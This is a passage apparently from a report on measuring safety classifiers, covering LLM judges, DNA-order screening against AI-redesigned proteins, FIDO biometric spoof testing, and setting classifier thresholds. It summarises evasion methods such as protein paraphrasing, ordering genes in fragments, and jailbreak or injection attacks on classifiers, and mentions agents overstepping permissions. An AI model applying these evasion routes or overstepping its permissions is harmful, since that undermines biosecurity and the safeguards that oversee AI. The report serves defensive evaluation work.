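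JudgeStressTest contains 971 answers on which at most one of the four judges agreed with the human label. Answers that are hard for some judges are also hard for others. One judge's accuracy fell to 17% on the answers that all the others got wrong. The set is therefore useful for comparing new judges, but a low score on it doesn't indicate a judge's everyday accuracy. Its answers also come from the same pool flagged by StrongREJECT, so it contains none of the harmful answers that StrongREJECT missed. A new judge that misses the same kinds of harmful answers could still score well.

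## Screening DNA orders for AI-designed proteins: a patch and a second score

Laboratories can order DNA online. A supplier builds the sequence the customer specifies, and living cells can then use it as instructions for making a protein. A few proteins are toxins or parts of dangerous viruses, so many suppliers screen orders before filling them.

Screening software compares each DNA order with databases of known pathogens and toxins and flags matches above a threshold, as *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* (2026) explains. Staff then check the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. A false alarm therefore takes up staff time and delays a legitimate order.

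Good screening software also compares the proteins that the DNA encodes, because many different DNA sequences can produce the same protein. A protein is a chain of small units that folds into a shape, and its function depends heavily on that shape. AI design software makes the comparison harder because it can propose a quite different chain that should fold into nearly the same shape. Microsoft calls this paraphrasing a protein, and screening software that looks for similarity can miss the result, much as a plagiarism checker can miss a reworded essay.

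Some tools that screen DNA orders don't use AI, but testing them raises the same problems as testing an AI safety classifier. Researchers used AI-designed proteins as the hostile test cases and scored the tools before and after a fix.

### Before and after the patches

In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used freely available software to design variants of proteins of concern, then tested them against four screening tools. They worked only on computers and made none of the proteins. The tools could not detect the variants reliably, and thousands got through, according to Microsoft, whose researchers led the study.

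The researchers and the tools' developers then wrote patches. Khan and Thorat (2026), in *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening*, report that the patched tools detected 97% of the variants that Wittmann and colleagues judged more likely to work, so about 3% of these still got through.

If each variant were an independent try, someone who ordered 23 of them would have a slightly better than even chance of getting one past a patched tool. But the tool would flag about 22 of the orders, and each flag can lead to an investigation of the customer. Failed attempts are much riskier here than with a chatbot, where an attacker can often rephrase a request and try again.

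The 97% may also be too high for new attacks, since the developers wrote the patches in response to this kind of variant. IDT, a DNA supplier that took part in the study, recommends continued testing against new variants.

The 97% figure should also be read alongside a false-positive rate, just as the fall in blocks by Fable 5's biology classifier had to be read alongside a catch rate. A screening tool could score well by flagging everything that looks AI-designed, but it would be useless to suppliers because ordinary protein engineers use the same design software.

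The researchers therefore included AI-redesigned versions of harmless proteins as controls. In a 2026 follow-up, one of the four patched tools had a high false-positive rate on such proteins. The follow-up tested only patched versions, so it does not show whether the patch caused this.

### Counting the variants that might work

Many AI-designed variants probably don't work as proteins at all, and missing one of those does no harm. Catching all of them could require a threshold so low that it also flags many ordinary orders, because a variant that barely resembles the original may match harmless proteins almost as well. It makes sense to set the must-flag rate mainly for variants that are likely to work.

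Anthropic could easily filter out attack prompts that didn't work by running them on a model without safety training. Testing a toxin variant directly would mean making it, so Wittmann and colleagues estimated function from predicted shape. They called a variant "more probably functional" if its predicted shape was close enough to the original's and the prediction software's confidence score for it was not much lower.

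A more general version gives each variant a weight:

weighted catch rate = sum of the weights of flagged variants / sum of all weights.

If each variant is weighted by the probability that it works, the result estimates the share of working variants that the tool catches. The weights could also reflect how severe the harm would be, as with Anthropic's scale for cyber jailbreaks. A catch rate for the "more probably functional" group alone is equivalent to giving those variants a weight of one and all others zero.

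The choice of weights can decide which tool looks better. In this invented example, a shape test has sorted 1,000 variants into 100 likely to work and 900 unlikely to work.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Likely variants caught (of 100) | 97 | 80 |
| Unlikely variants caught (of 900) | 450 | 810 |
| Catch rate, all variants equal | 55% | 89% |
| Catch rate for working variants, if 50% of the likely group and 1% of the unlikely group work | 90% | 82% |
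| Catch rate for working variants, if 10% of the likely group and 5% of the unlikely group work | 59% | 88% |

Tool A is better if the shape test separates working from non-working variants well. If it separates them poorly, Tool B is better by a wide margin, because most of the working variants are then in the group the test rated unlikely to work. Tool A catches 97% of the likely group in both cases, so that figure alone doesn't show how many dangerous variants would get through.

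### The laboratory check

Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues tested part of this assumption in the laboratory (*Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, 2025). They used AI to design variants of harmless proteins, which stood in for dangerous ones, and measured whether the variants were still active. Some variants did not keep the original protein's activity even though their predicted shapes were similar to its shape. The researchers concluded that the design software could not yet reliably rewrite a protein so that it both stayed active and evaded screening.

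This suggests that the "more probably functional" group contains many variants that don't work, and that the missed 3% is less dangerous than it sounds. The changes that help a variant evade screening also tend to make it less similar to a protein known to work.

The result is less informative about the opposite error, where variants that fail the shape test work anyway. Any such variants would be dangerous but aren't counted in the 97%. To estimate how common they are, researchers would need to make and test a sample of the rejected variants, just as people can find a judge's misses only by reading the answers it did not flag. Harmless stand-ins may also tolerate redesign better or worse than toxins do. Several of the researchers had worked on the original study, so the check was not fully independent.

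The finding will also go out of date. Another version of the same paper limits it to design models in common use in early 2024. Better design software could turn many of today's unlikely variants into working ones, and a screening tool's weighted catch rate could then fall even if the tool stayed the same. Ikonomova and colleagues say that repeating the laboratory work takes considerable time, skill and money.

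### A second test, on shorter pieces

Someone trying to avoid detection might order a gene in pieces and assemble it later. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested the four patched tools on pieces of 5,505 sequences, including both AI-designed variants and the original proteins. The pieces were 25 to 200 nucleotides (DNA letters) long. For the harmless set, they cut up 1,036 sequences, 980 of them AI-designed.

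Two of the tools performed about as well on pieces of roughly 50 nucleotides as on whole sequences. A third missed more as the pieces got shorter, and the fourth flagged too many harmless sequences at every length. Other versions of the third and fourth tools did better, including some that their developers built in response to these results.

These results can't replace the 97%, because the researchers included only variants that at least three of the four tools had already flagged whole. That made sense for finding out whether cutting up a sequence hides it, but it excluded the variants that two or more tools had missed. Even a perfect score on the pieces wouldn't show that the tools can catch those variants.

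The researchers counted a sequence as flagged if the tool flagged any piece of it. This rule makes sense for security, since one dangerous piece is reason enough to examine an order, but it also increases false alarms. If a tool wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pieces and its mistakes were independent, it would flag about 18% of harmless genes cut into 20 pieces.

The article summarises each tool's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which combines all four counts in the confusion matrix:

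MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP and FP are true and false positives, and TN and FN are true and false negatives. A perfect tool scores 1, guessing scores about 0, and a tool that is always wrong scores −1. On 50-nucleotide pieces, the tools scored between about 0.5 and 0.8.

Tools with very different error rates can have the same MCC. On a set of 5,505 harmful and 1,036 harmless sequences, a tool that missed 10% of the harmful ones and raised no false alarms would score 0.77. So would a tool that caught every harmful sequence but flagged 37% of the harmless ones. A supplier might well accept the first tool but could hardly use the second. Like F1, MCC also depends on the proportion of harmful sequences in the test set. Suppliers comparing tools need to see the catch rate and the false-positive rate separately.

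### A corpus that few people may see

Wittmann and colleagues did not publish the data from the follow-up. The files contain the sequence pieces and each tool's screening results, which an attacker could use to identify designs that get through. Researchers can request access through the Geneva-based International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS).

Restricting access is a reasonable precaution, but it weakens the public evidence. Outside researchers without access can't run a new tool on the same material, check the labels or see how much the misses cluster in a few proteins. Clustering is a concern because the corpus contains many variants of the same original proteins, although the follow-up used at most ten variants for each combination of protein and design method.

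The people who have access also have an interest in the results. Staff of companies that make screening tools or sell DNA, and of IBBIS itself, co-wrote the follow-up. Their participation was necessary because developers had to patch their own tools, but it makes an outside re-test more valuable.

Secrecy can also leave readers knowing more about false alarms than about misses. Khan and Thorat describe an evaluation of BLAST, a general-purpose program for finding similar sequences that many screeners rely on. On average, 34% of its results wrongly indicated a resemblance to a sequence of concern. The evaluators published that figure but withheld the cases in which BLAST missed something dangerous, and both decisions are defensible. Khan and Thorat add that a few suppliers are known to test their own screening systems by attacking them, but the results are not public, and the field has no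 standard measures for such tests.

The corpus is hidden from attackers, but the developers who wrote the patches have seen it, so it isn't a held-out set. Testing a patch on new variants requires a second collection hidden from the developers too, like the attacks that Apollo Research withheld from Anthropic.

A trusted institution could hold that second collection, run each supplier's software on it and publish only the rates. Outsiders would still have to trust the institution's choice of material, but they could compare tools and versions without seeing the sequences. Ikonomova and colleagues also offer their harmless test proteins as a benchmark for design software, which other laboratories could use to check how often new variants keep working. The results would help update the weights, but not the catch rates for dangerous proteins.

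### Shared tests and official rules

NIST has built a shared test set for the baseline task of recognising known sequences of concern. EBRC (2025), a research consortium for engineering biology, reported in November that IBBIS, MITRE and SecureDNA were working towards outside assessments that use the set. All four tools in the follow-up had already shown they could detect natural sequences of concern in pieces of 50 nucleotides or shorter. Their scores on AI-designed variants still differed widely, so passing the baseline test is weak evidence that a tool can detect redesigned proteins.

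US rules long left testing largely to suppliers. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security says that under the 2024 framework, suppliers could choose their own screening software and were to apply NIST standards where these existed. The framework was due to become stricter on 13 October 2026. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) describes the change as a move from screening for resemblance to screening for function. Less than two weeks before the deadline, Ram wrote that the government had not issued the promised guidance.

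Judging a protein's function directly would address the weakness that AI design exploits. *Beyond sequence similarity* (2026) argues that this is feasible because working proteins must satisfy physical and chemical constraints that software can learn, and proposes starting with toxins. But Wittmann and colleagues wrote in July that no screening tool of this kind was ready for use. They also doubt that a 50-nucleotide piece always contains enough information to show what a heavily redesigned protein does. When it doesn't, a supplier might need to consider the rest of the order and the customer.

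On 5 November the White House replaced the framework. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026) explains that suppliers to federally funded life scientists will have to screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that NIST has verified. NIST will write the standards, maintain the method for deciding which sequences are of concern, and attack the screening systems to find weaknesses. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

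This moves the main test from the supplier to an outside body, because suppliers have commercial reasons to be lenient. Gammack, an executive of a DNA company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money, delays some orders and sometimes means turning a customer away, while a competitor that skips it may win the sale. The new policy doesn't fully solve this problem because it doesn't cover privately funded buyers.

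Drew Endy of Stanford University, quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), calls the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but warns that NIST has a lot to do in little time, with uncertain funding.

NTI wants Congress to extend verified screening to all suppliers and to authorise NIST to test the screening software against AI-designed sequences too. NIST would need its own restricted set of these sequences and would have to keep adding variants from newer design software, with new estimates of which ones are likely to work.

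## Face and fingerprint spoof detection: limits and re-certification written into a standard

Since 2018, face and fingerprint recognition has had the kind of outside testing now planned for DNA screening. There are published limits on both kinds of error and written rules about which changes require a new test.

Face and fingerprint recognition systems unlock phones, or check that someone opening a bank account online looks like the photo in their passport. An attacker may hold a photograph up to the camera, wear a mask, use a fake finger or play a synthetic video on a screen. A spoof detector is designed to distinguish such imitations from a live person. A separate component, the matcher, checks whether the face or finger belongs to the right person.

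### Why the worst type counts

The usual method for testing spoof detectors comes from ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023), an international standard known as ISO/IEC 30107-3. Testers group attacks into types. Each type covers imitations of different people made by the same production method, so paper masks of 15 people would be one type. For each type, the testers calculate

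attack acceptance rate = attacks accepted as genuine / all attacks of that type.

The field's main rates correspond to measures for AI classifiers:

| Rate | What it measures | Equivalent for an AI classifier |
|---|---|---|
| APCER (attack presentation classification error rate) | share of one type of attack that the spoof detector accepts | miss rate for one category |
| BPCER (bona fide presentation classification error rate) | share of genuine users that the spoof detector rejects | false-positive rate |
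| IAPAR (impostor attack presentation accept rate) | share of one type of attack that gets past both detector and matcher | end-to-end miss rate |
| FRR (false reject rate) | share of genuine users that the whole system rejects | end-to-end false-positive rate |

For attacks of similar difficulty, testers report the success rate of the most successful type, not the average across types. An average can mislead because attackers choose their method. In this invented example, two detectors each face 14 types of attack, with 150 attempts per type.

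| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks accepted | all 150 of one type, none of the other 13 | 10 of each type |
| Average acceptance rate | 7.1% | 6.7% |
| Worst type's acceptance rate | 100% | 6.7% |

The averages are almost equal, but anyone who discovers which type of attack Detector A misses can get in every time. The AI detector MTK had the same problem on Llama-3, where it missed nearly all the attacks in one family.

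The rule works only if the types are narrow enough. If testers grouped Detector A's weak type with nine of the others, the group's acceptance rate would be 10%.

The standard covers only testing methods and reporting (ISO/IEC, 2023), so laboratories and certifiers have to set their own pass marks. According to iBeta's *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022* (2022), the laboratory's harder spoof-detection test used 750 attacks of five types and allowed 1% to succeed. If that limit applied to the total, all seven permitted successes could come from one type, in which case 4.7% of that type's attacks (7 of 150) would succeed.

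### FIDO's limits

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops passwordless sign-in standards, turned the method into a pass-or-fail test. Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance launches biometric certification program to grow industry trust* (2018) quotes the alliance's director as saying that border control and law enforcement already had mature assessment programmes, but the consumer market had none.

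Version 4.1 of the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) sets the current limits. One programme certifies components for devices such as phones, and another certifies services that compare a selfie with an identity document.

| | Device component, levels 1 and 1+ | Device component, levels 2 and 2+ | Face verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted attacks, each type | 15% | 7% | 7% |
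| Accepted attacks, all types together | no limit | no limit | 4% |
| Rejected genuine users | 7% (level 1) or 5% (level 1+) | 7% (level 2) or 5% (level 2+) | 7%, or 5% at level 2 if the system receives the document photo electronically |
| Attack types tested | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| People imitated | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| People in the test of wrongful rejections | 25 or 245 | 25 or 245 | 25 or 100 |

The laboratory makes one imitation of each person for each type, 210 in all, and tries each imitation ten times. That gives 150 attempts per type and 2,100 in total. The 7% limit allows at most 10 successes per type, the 15% limit allows 22, and the 4% limit allows 84 across all types.

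Face verification needs both a limit for each type of spoof and an overall limit. Detector B would pass the limit for each type but fail the overall one, with 140 successful spoofs. With only the overall limit, a detector could pass even if one type of spoof succeeded in 84 of its 150 attempts.

Six of the attack types must be simple enough for a layperson to prepare within a day, such as a printed photograph. The other eight, such as a paper mask, take up to a week and some skill to prepare. FIDO doesn't require tests of expert attacks, such as silicone masks and 3D-printed faces, so a certificate is no evidence of resistance to them.

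The laboratory also has to check that its imitations are good enough for a fair test, for example by trying them on a system without a spoof detector, much as Anthropic screened its attack prompts.

The vendor chooses the threshold but must keep it the same throughout the test, so it can't use a strict setting to block attacks and a lenient one to admit genuine users. If the system fails to capture a usable image, the laboratory counts an attack as blocked, but it counts a genuine user as rejected if they fail on every attempt.

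Wrongful rejections may be more common in everyday use than in the test, because FIDO requires participants who know the system and want to succeed, and the laboratory does not have to test every environment that makes rejections more likely. An optional test limits wrongful rejections to 6% in each of three age groups, two gender groups and three skin-tone groups, which applies the worst-category rule to false positives.

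### What the laboratory does

Vendors hire a FIDO-accredited laboratory. The laboratory chooses the attack types, and FIDO's staff approve the test plan, review the report and decide whether to issue a certificate. For software-only products, the laboratory must have sole control of the test copy.

At least four of the harder attack types must be tailored to the product's technology, which lets the laboratory look for weaknesses that a general list would miss. But the laboratory must give the vendor the recipes and materials well before the test, so the vendor can prepare for those attacks. The result is therefore weaker evidence about unfamiliar attacks than Apollo Research's re-test of Claude Code, which used withheld attacks.

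The laboratory sends its report to the vendor and then to FIDO, and only the vendor may share it with anyone else. FIDO publishes a few figures for products that pass. These are from FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Certified Products* and a later version of the list by the FIDO Alliance:

| Face-verification product | Accepted attacks | Rejected genuine users |
|---|---|---|
| iProov Dynamic Liveness | 0.00% | 0.14% |
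| Candour-Biometrics | 1.76% | 4.40% |
| Aware Remote Identity Verification | 1.05% | 3.60% |

The rates for Candour and Aware match 37 and 22 successes in 2,100 attempts, so they appear to be averages over all types. Buyers know that no type exceeded 7%, but they can't see which type succeeded most often or how close it came to the limit. Candour's 37 successes must have come from at least four types, because a product fails if any one type succeeds more than ten times.

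### How much a pass proves

To allow for chance in the test of genuine users, FIDO requires the upper end of an 80% confidence interval for the rejection rate to be below the limit. The laboratory finds the interval by recalculating the rate at least 1,000 times, each time from a random sample of the participants and then of each person's attempts. This method accounts for the fact that attempts by the same person tend to have similar results.

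If the system rejects nobody, FIDO uses a version of the rule of three in which the upper limit is about 1.61/n at 80% confidence. In the smallest test, n is the number of participants (25), not the number of attempts (250), so the upper limit is 6.4%, just below the required 7%.

The laboratory compares the observed rate of accepted attacks directly with the limit, with no allowance for sampling error. The 7% limit permits up to ten successes in 150 attempts, and all ten could come from one mask that worked every time. Even with no successes, the true acceptance rate could be as high as 2% if all 150 attempts were independent, or 18% if the ten attempts with each mask always had the same result.

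Testing many types of spoof partly makes up for this, since each type is another chance for a detector to fail. If attempts were independent, a detector that accepted 5% of spoofs of each type would meet the 7% limit on all 14 types only about one time in seven. FIDO expects vendors to aim well below the limits so that they don't fail by chance.

### How the limits have changed

A draft from January 2018 let up to 20% of attacks succeed for most types, and almost half for one simple type and one harder type. Version 2.0 introduced the 7% limit in August 2020. In September 2021 FIDO added a lower level of certification with a 15% limit, reduced the number of people imitated from 25 to 15 and increased the number of harder attack types from six to eight. Imitating fewer people made the result for each attack type less precise.

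The limit on wrongful rejections rose from 3% in a 2017 draft to 5% in 2020, and the current basic levels allow 7%. In August 2023, FIDO expanded both groups of attacks to include deepfake videos played to the camera. The face-verification programme introduced the 4% limit on all attacks combined in 2024.

### Which changes require a new test

The certification policy of the FIDO Alliance (2024) ties the amount of re-testing to the kind of change. A partial re-certification, called delta certification, updates the existing certificate. For device components, the main rules are:

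| Change | What FIDO requires |
|---|---|
| A variation that the laboratory reviewed in the original certification | nothing further |
| A new product with the certified functions unchanged | a declaration from the vendor, which FIDO reviews |
| Minor software change with no effect on matching | delta certification, with a written justification from the vendor |
| Minor hardware change with no effect on performance | delta certification, with a justification and the vendor's own test data, which the laboratory reviews |
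| Major software change that affects matching, with the same sensor | delta certification, with a laboratory re-test on data from the earlier test |
| Major hardware change, or any hardware change that affects performance | new certification |
| Any software change if the sensor also changes | new certification |

The laboratory may reuse the earlier data only if the vendor has never received it, which keeps the data held out. But the software rules refer to matching, so it is less clear what a vendor must do after an update that changes only the spoof detector. An unnoticed rise in accepted attacks would be most likely after such an update.

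For face verification, the vendor has to report any significant software update or newly found vulnerability to FIDO, whose staff decide whether the product needs a delta certification, a new certification or no further testing. In the related programme for sign-in devices, FIDO Alliance's *Certification Maintenance and Updates* counts even a clarification in the user guidance as a change to assess.

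A face-verification certificate lasts three years, with a six-month grace period to complete a new test. A delta certification doesn't extend it. The certificate the FIDO Alliance (2024) issued to iProov in July 2024 has an expiry date of January 2028, which seems to include the grace period. If FIDO learns of a problem before a certificate expires, it can require a delta certification and suspend the certificate. A suspension of more than 180 days leads to revocation.

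The policy lists no expiry date for device components, and a new version of the requirements doesn't cancel existing certificates. FIDO Alliance's *Resource Documentation* shows that version 3.0, which predates the deepfake tests, was due to stay in use until December 2024. A face-recognition component certified under that version could therefore still hold a valid certificate without having been tested against deepfakes.

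### Video that bypasses the camera

An attacker can also bypass the camera and feed a recorded or synthetic video directly into the system's data stream. ISO/IEC 30107-3 doesn't cover these injection attacks. FIDO requires face-verification vendors to describe their protections, but the laboratory checks only the description. A product could therefore accept no attacks in testing and be certified without anyone having tried an injection. FIDO says future versions may require laboratories to attempt one.

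Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reports experts' warnings that an attacker can repeat a successful injection in large numbers. Attacks with masks or photographs usually take manual work each time. In another Biometric Update article, *Fraud evolved Ingenium spotlights biometric injection attacks and IAD assurance*, Allgrove of the test laboratory Ingenium calls detection of attacks at the camera fairly mature. Injection is the industry's main worry in 2026.

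Europe has had a technical specification for testing detectors of biometric data injection attacks, CEN/TS 18099, since November 2024. According to iTeh's *Biometric data injection attack detection*, it is initially valid for three years, with a consultation after two on whether to make it a full European standard. Testers rate attacks by factors such as the time, expertise and equipment they require. These ratings can fall as technology makes an attack easier, according to Biometric Update's sponsored article *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026). An attack could therefore move from the hardest test to an easier one without anyone rewriting the standard.

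The European specification also allows a higher false-alarm rate than FIDO's. iProov (2026) says a system may reject up to 15% of legitimate users under the specification, and reports a rate of 1.3% for its own product.

The international version, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometrics — Biometric data injection attack detection*, was still a working draft in mid-2026, with publication planned for 2027. It builds on the European specification, and experts were discussing a minimum list of attack methods for it. ISO/IEC has also registered a project on testing deepfake detectors in biometric systems, which is at an earlier stage.

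Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* reports that the biometrics experts writing the standard estimate how often an attack succeeds, while the IT security experts working with them ask whether one succeeds at all. AI developers use both approaches, with fixed test sets and paid red teams. For injection, the yes-or-no answer may be more useful, because an attack that works once can often be repeated until someone fixes the flaw.

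### What carries over to language-model classifiers

An AI company could adopt the worst-category rule and the use of outside laboratories with few changes, as long as each category contains enough independent test items. It could also adopt re-certification triggers like FIDO's. FIDO requires a new certification when the camera sensor changes, because a new sensor changes what the detector receives. A new main model likewise changes what a classifier receives if the classifier reads the model's answers. Under a comparable rule, OpenAI would have had to retest its biology monitors for GPT-5 before carrying over their scores from ChatGPT agent.

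The list of attack types is harder to copy for text classifiers. A spoof at the camera has to be a physical object or an image on a screen, so a committee can list the main kinds and revise the list every few years. People can invent a new disguise for a text request in an afternoon and combine it with many old ones. A worst-category limit would cover only the disguises testers had thought of.

Labels are also more reliable in biometrics, because testers know when they are presenting a mask, whereas some of AmPermBench's labels for Claude Code's actions were open to dispute.

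A three-year certificate is also better suited to products that change slowly. Anthropic retrained Fable 5's cybersecurity and biology classifiers within two months of launch. iBeta's harder spoof test took six to eight weeks. If an AI classifier needed a test that long after every update, it could be uncertified for much of the time it was in use.

FIDO's limits also reflect a narrower kind of harm. FIDO requires face-verification services to stop a user after five attempts. If a service accepted 7% of spoofs, an attacker would have about a 30% chance of getting in within five independent tries, and a smaller chance if the same mask kept failing. Success would usually give access to one person's account, and attacking someone else would take a new imitation. But anyone can copy a working jailbreak, so a 7% miss rate could be far too high for a classifier meant to block help with weapons.

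## Choosing the required catch rate and the false-positive limit

FIDO publishes the error rates that a face-recognition product must stay under, but developers of AI safety classifiers mostly choose their own limits. The eight cases differ in almost everything that was measured.

| Case | What it screens | Harmful test material | Catch rate | False-positive figure | Unit | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
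| Constitutional Classifiers, final system | exchanges with Claude | attacks by a paid red team | none published; one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries | 0.05% | exchange | Anthropic and paid attackers |
| OpenAI's two biology monitors for ChatGPT agent | messages, tool calls and answers | biology content (first tier); deliberately hard cases (second tier) | 96.0% (at least 95% required); 83.8% | 26%; 35% | flag | OpenAI |
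| Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier | requests | one technique from Amazon's report | over 99% | under 5%, all classifiers | session | Anthropic |
| Claude Code's auto mode, March version | an agent's actions | 52 real cases of overstepping; 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 83%; 94.3% | 0.4% | action | Anthropic |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, an open guard model | prompts | 935 harmful prompts | 82.0% | 8.8% | harmless prompt | Young |
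| ShieldGemma as a judge | answers | 50 harmful answers | 50% | 10% | harmless answer | Eiras and colleagues |
| DNA screening | DNA orders | AI-designed variants judged likelier to work | 97% | 34%, for BLAST | database match | researchers and tool developers |
| FIDO face verification | faces shown to a camera | 14 types of spoof, 150 attempts each | at least 93% of each type required | at most 7% allowed | genuine user | accredited laboratories |

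Each false-positive figure uses a different unit, and the figures in a row don't always come from the same version or tool. Anthropic reported the 5% for Fable 5 at launch, before the retraining that produced the 99%. The 34% for DNA screening comes from a general search program, not from the patched tools.

Converting a false-positive rate per action or per exchange into a rate per session requires an assumption about session length. Auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4% of ordinary actions. If a session contains 200 actions and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block is 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 55%. By the same method, the Constitutional Classifiers' rate of 0.05% per exchange would affect about 1% of sessions with 20 exchanges.

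The errors are probably not independent, since some projects involve more unusual commands than others. A session of 200 actions would still have 0.8 false blocks on average, but if they all fell in a tenth of sessions, those sessions would average eight each and the rest would have none. An operator who wants to know how many people a classifier annoys should therefore count affected sessions or users directly.

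### One classifier, three thresholds

An operator can choose a threshold by limiting false alarms, limiting misses, or weighing the two against each other. Suppose the service in the earlier base-rate example, with 100 harmful requests among a million a day, can run its classifier at any of three thresholds. The last three columns add up each threshold's daily errors, counting a miss as equal to a different number of false alarms in each column.

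| Threshold | Catch rate | False-positive rate | Misses | False alarms | Cost if a miss equals 100 false alarms | Cost if it equals 1,000 | Cost if it equals 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.05% | 20 | 500 | 2,500 | 20,500 | 2,000,500 |
| Middle | 95% | 0.5% | 5 | 5,000 | 5,500 | 10,000 | 505,000 |
| Low | 99% | 5% | 1 | 50,000 | 50,100 | 51,000 | 150,000 |

The operator has to use the high threshold if its false-positive limit is 0.1%, and the low one if its required catch rate is 99%. If it instead considers a miss as bad as 1,000 false alarms and minimises the total harm from both, it will use the middle one.

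### Limiting the false alarms

Anthropic set the thresholds of its Constitutional Classifiers by starting from a limit on refusals. An operator can check such a limit on unlabelled live traffic. The limit also makes versions easy to compare, because the better version is the one that catches more at the same false-positive rate.

The weakness of this method is that the false-positive budget determines the catch rate. In the example, a budget of 0.1% lets through 20 of the 100 harmful requests, and the method gives the operator no way to judge whether that is acceptable. A budget based on users' patience also stays the same when the main model becomes more dangerous. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers specify how their safeguard requirements tighten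 as a model becomes more helpful for biological misuse.

A limit on the average false-positive rate can also let nearly all the wrongful refusals fall on a small group of users. If a classifier wrongly refuses 0.05% of all traffic, and all of those refusals fall on the 1% of traffic that concerns chemistry, it wrongly refuses 5% of chemistry requests.

### Limiting the misses

Setting a required catch rate for each category of harm suits a classifier whose false alarms cause few problems, such as OpenAI's topic classifier. The operator must also decide in advance which harms matter most, so that a high catch rate for spam can't make up for a low one for weapons.

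A classifier can meet any required catch rate by flagging everything. If it can't easily tell harmful requests from harmless ones, a strict requirement pushes it toward flagging both, as happened with Fable 5's biology classifier at launch. False positives also add up across categories. Ten classifiers that each flag 0.5% of harmless requests will together flag 5% if their mistakes don't overlap, even though each classifier's rate looks reasonable alone.

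A must-flag rate also means little unless the operator fixes the hostile corpus, since disguised requests are harder to catch than plainly worded ones.

### Putting a price on both errors

Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, given everything the classifier can detect about it. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. Blocking the request has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and letting it through has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

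p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the operator should block any request with more than a 1/1,001 probability of being harmful, or about 0.1%. This threshold follows directly from that ratio, but it can feel wrong because only about one in a thousand requests right at the threshold would be harmful. Anyone who finds it unacceptable probably doesn't believe that a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

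A classifier's score is rarely a probability of this kind. Suppose its developers trained it on equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, and a score of 0.9 accurately indicates a 90% chance of harm in that mix. On traffic where one request in 10,000 is harmful, the same score means a chance of about 0.09%, just below the threshold. The operator should therefore block at scores above about 0.91. If harmful requests became ten times as common, the right cut-off would fall to about 0.5, even with the same classifier and the same weight given to each kind of error.

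Pricing both errors works best for frequent harms with known costs, such as payment fraud, where an operator can look up what past misses cost. It can also help when the cost is known only roughly. In the example, the middle threshold is the cheapest of the three if a miss costs between 300 and 11,250 times as much as a false alarm. An operator who is confident that the true figure lies in that range doesn't need a more exact estimate.

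False positives and missed detections often harm different people. A wrongly refused customer may cancel a subscription, while the victim of a fraud that the model helped with may never have heard of the company. An operator that counts only its own losses will set the blocking threshold too high.

### When nobody knows what a miss would cost

The catch rate and false-positive limit are hardest to choose for a classifier that detects requests for help with biological weapons. Most requests it missed would probably cause no harm, because the person would fail at a later step, but a single miss could contribute to a catastrophe. After multiplying that small chance by the enormous harm, one reasonable person could conclude that a miss is as bad as ten thousand false alarms, and another that it is as bad as a billion.

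The first figure gives a threshold of about 0.01%, and the second gives one of about 0.0000001%, or one in a billion. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, the second threshold would block almost every request, including ones that look ordinary. The formula's answer depends almost entirely on a number that nobody can justify.

The expected number of misses is also uncertain. If a new disguise appears that the classifier never catches, misses at the low threshold could rise from one a day to hundreds.

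An operator who starts from a false-positive budget is still weighing misses against false alarms, because every threshold implies how many false alarms a miss is worth. Using the high threshold in the example when the middle one is available means acting as if a miss were no worse than 300 false alarms. That may be right for rude language, but I doubt many operators would openly say it about weapons. Working out the implied ratio is a useful check on a budget chosen for other reasons.

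In such cases, it seems more sensible to set both a minimum catch rate and a maximum false-positive rate before testing, and to treat the classifier as inadequate if no threshold meets both. Requiring a catch rate of at least 99% and a false-positive rate of at most 0.5% would rule out all three thresholds in the example. The operator would then have to improve the classifier, make false alarms less disruptive, restrict who can use the model, or not release it. The operator could also relax one of the limits to avoid an embarrassing result, so it helps to have written both down first.

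### What happens after a flag

A false-positive budget depends on what a flag does. A less disruptive response costs harmless users less, but it may also prevent less harm. If r is the share of the harm that a flag prevents, the rule becomes

p > C_FP / (C_FP + r × C_FN).

An outright refusal prevents most of the harm but leaves a harmless user without an answer. The operator can instead have a weaker model answer, as with Fable 5. Suppose this is a tenth as bad for a harmless user as a refusal and prevents 80% of the harm. If missing a harmful request is as bad as refusing 1,000 harmless ones, the operator can justify sending a request to the weaker model when the chance that it is harmful is at least 0.0125%, compared with about 0.1% for a refusal. The advantage would shrink as the weaker model became capable enough to help an attacker.

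In auto mode, a false block usually means the agent has to try once more, which does little harm unless it gives up on the task instead of finding another way to do it. An average of 0.8 false blocks per session may be acceptable when most of them cause a delay of a few seconds, but the same rate of refusals in a chat would drive people away.

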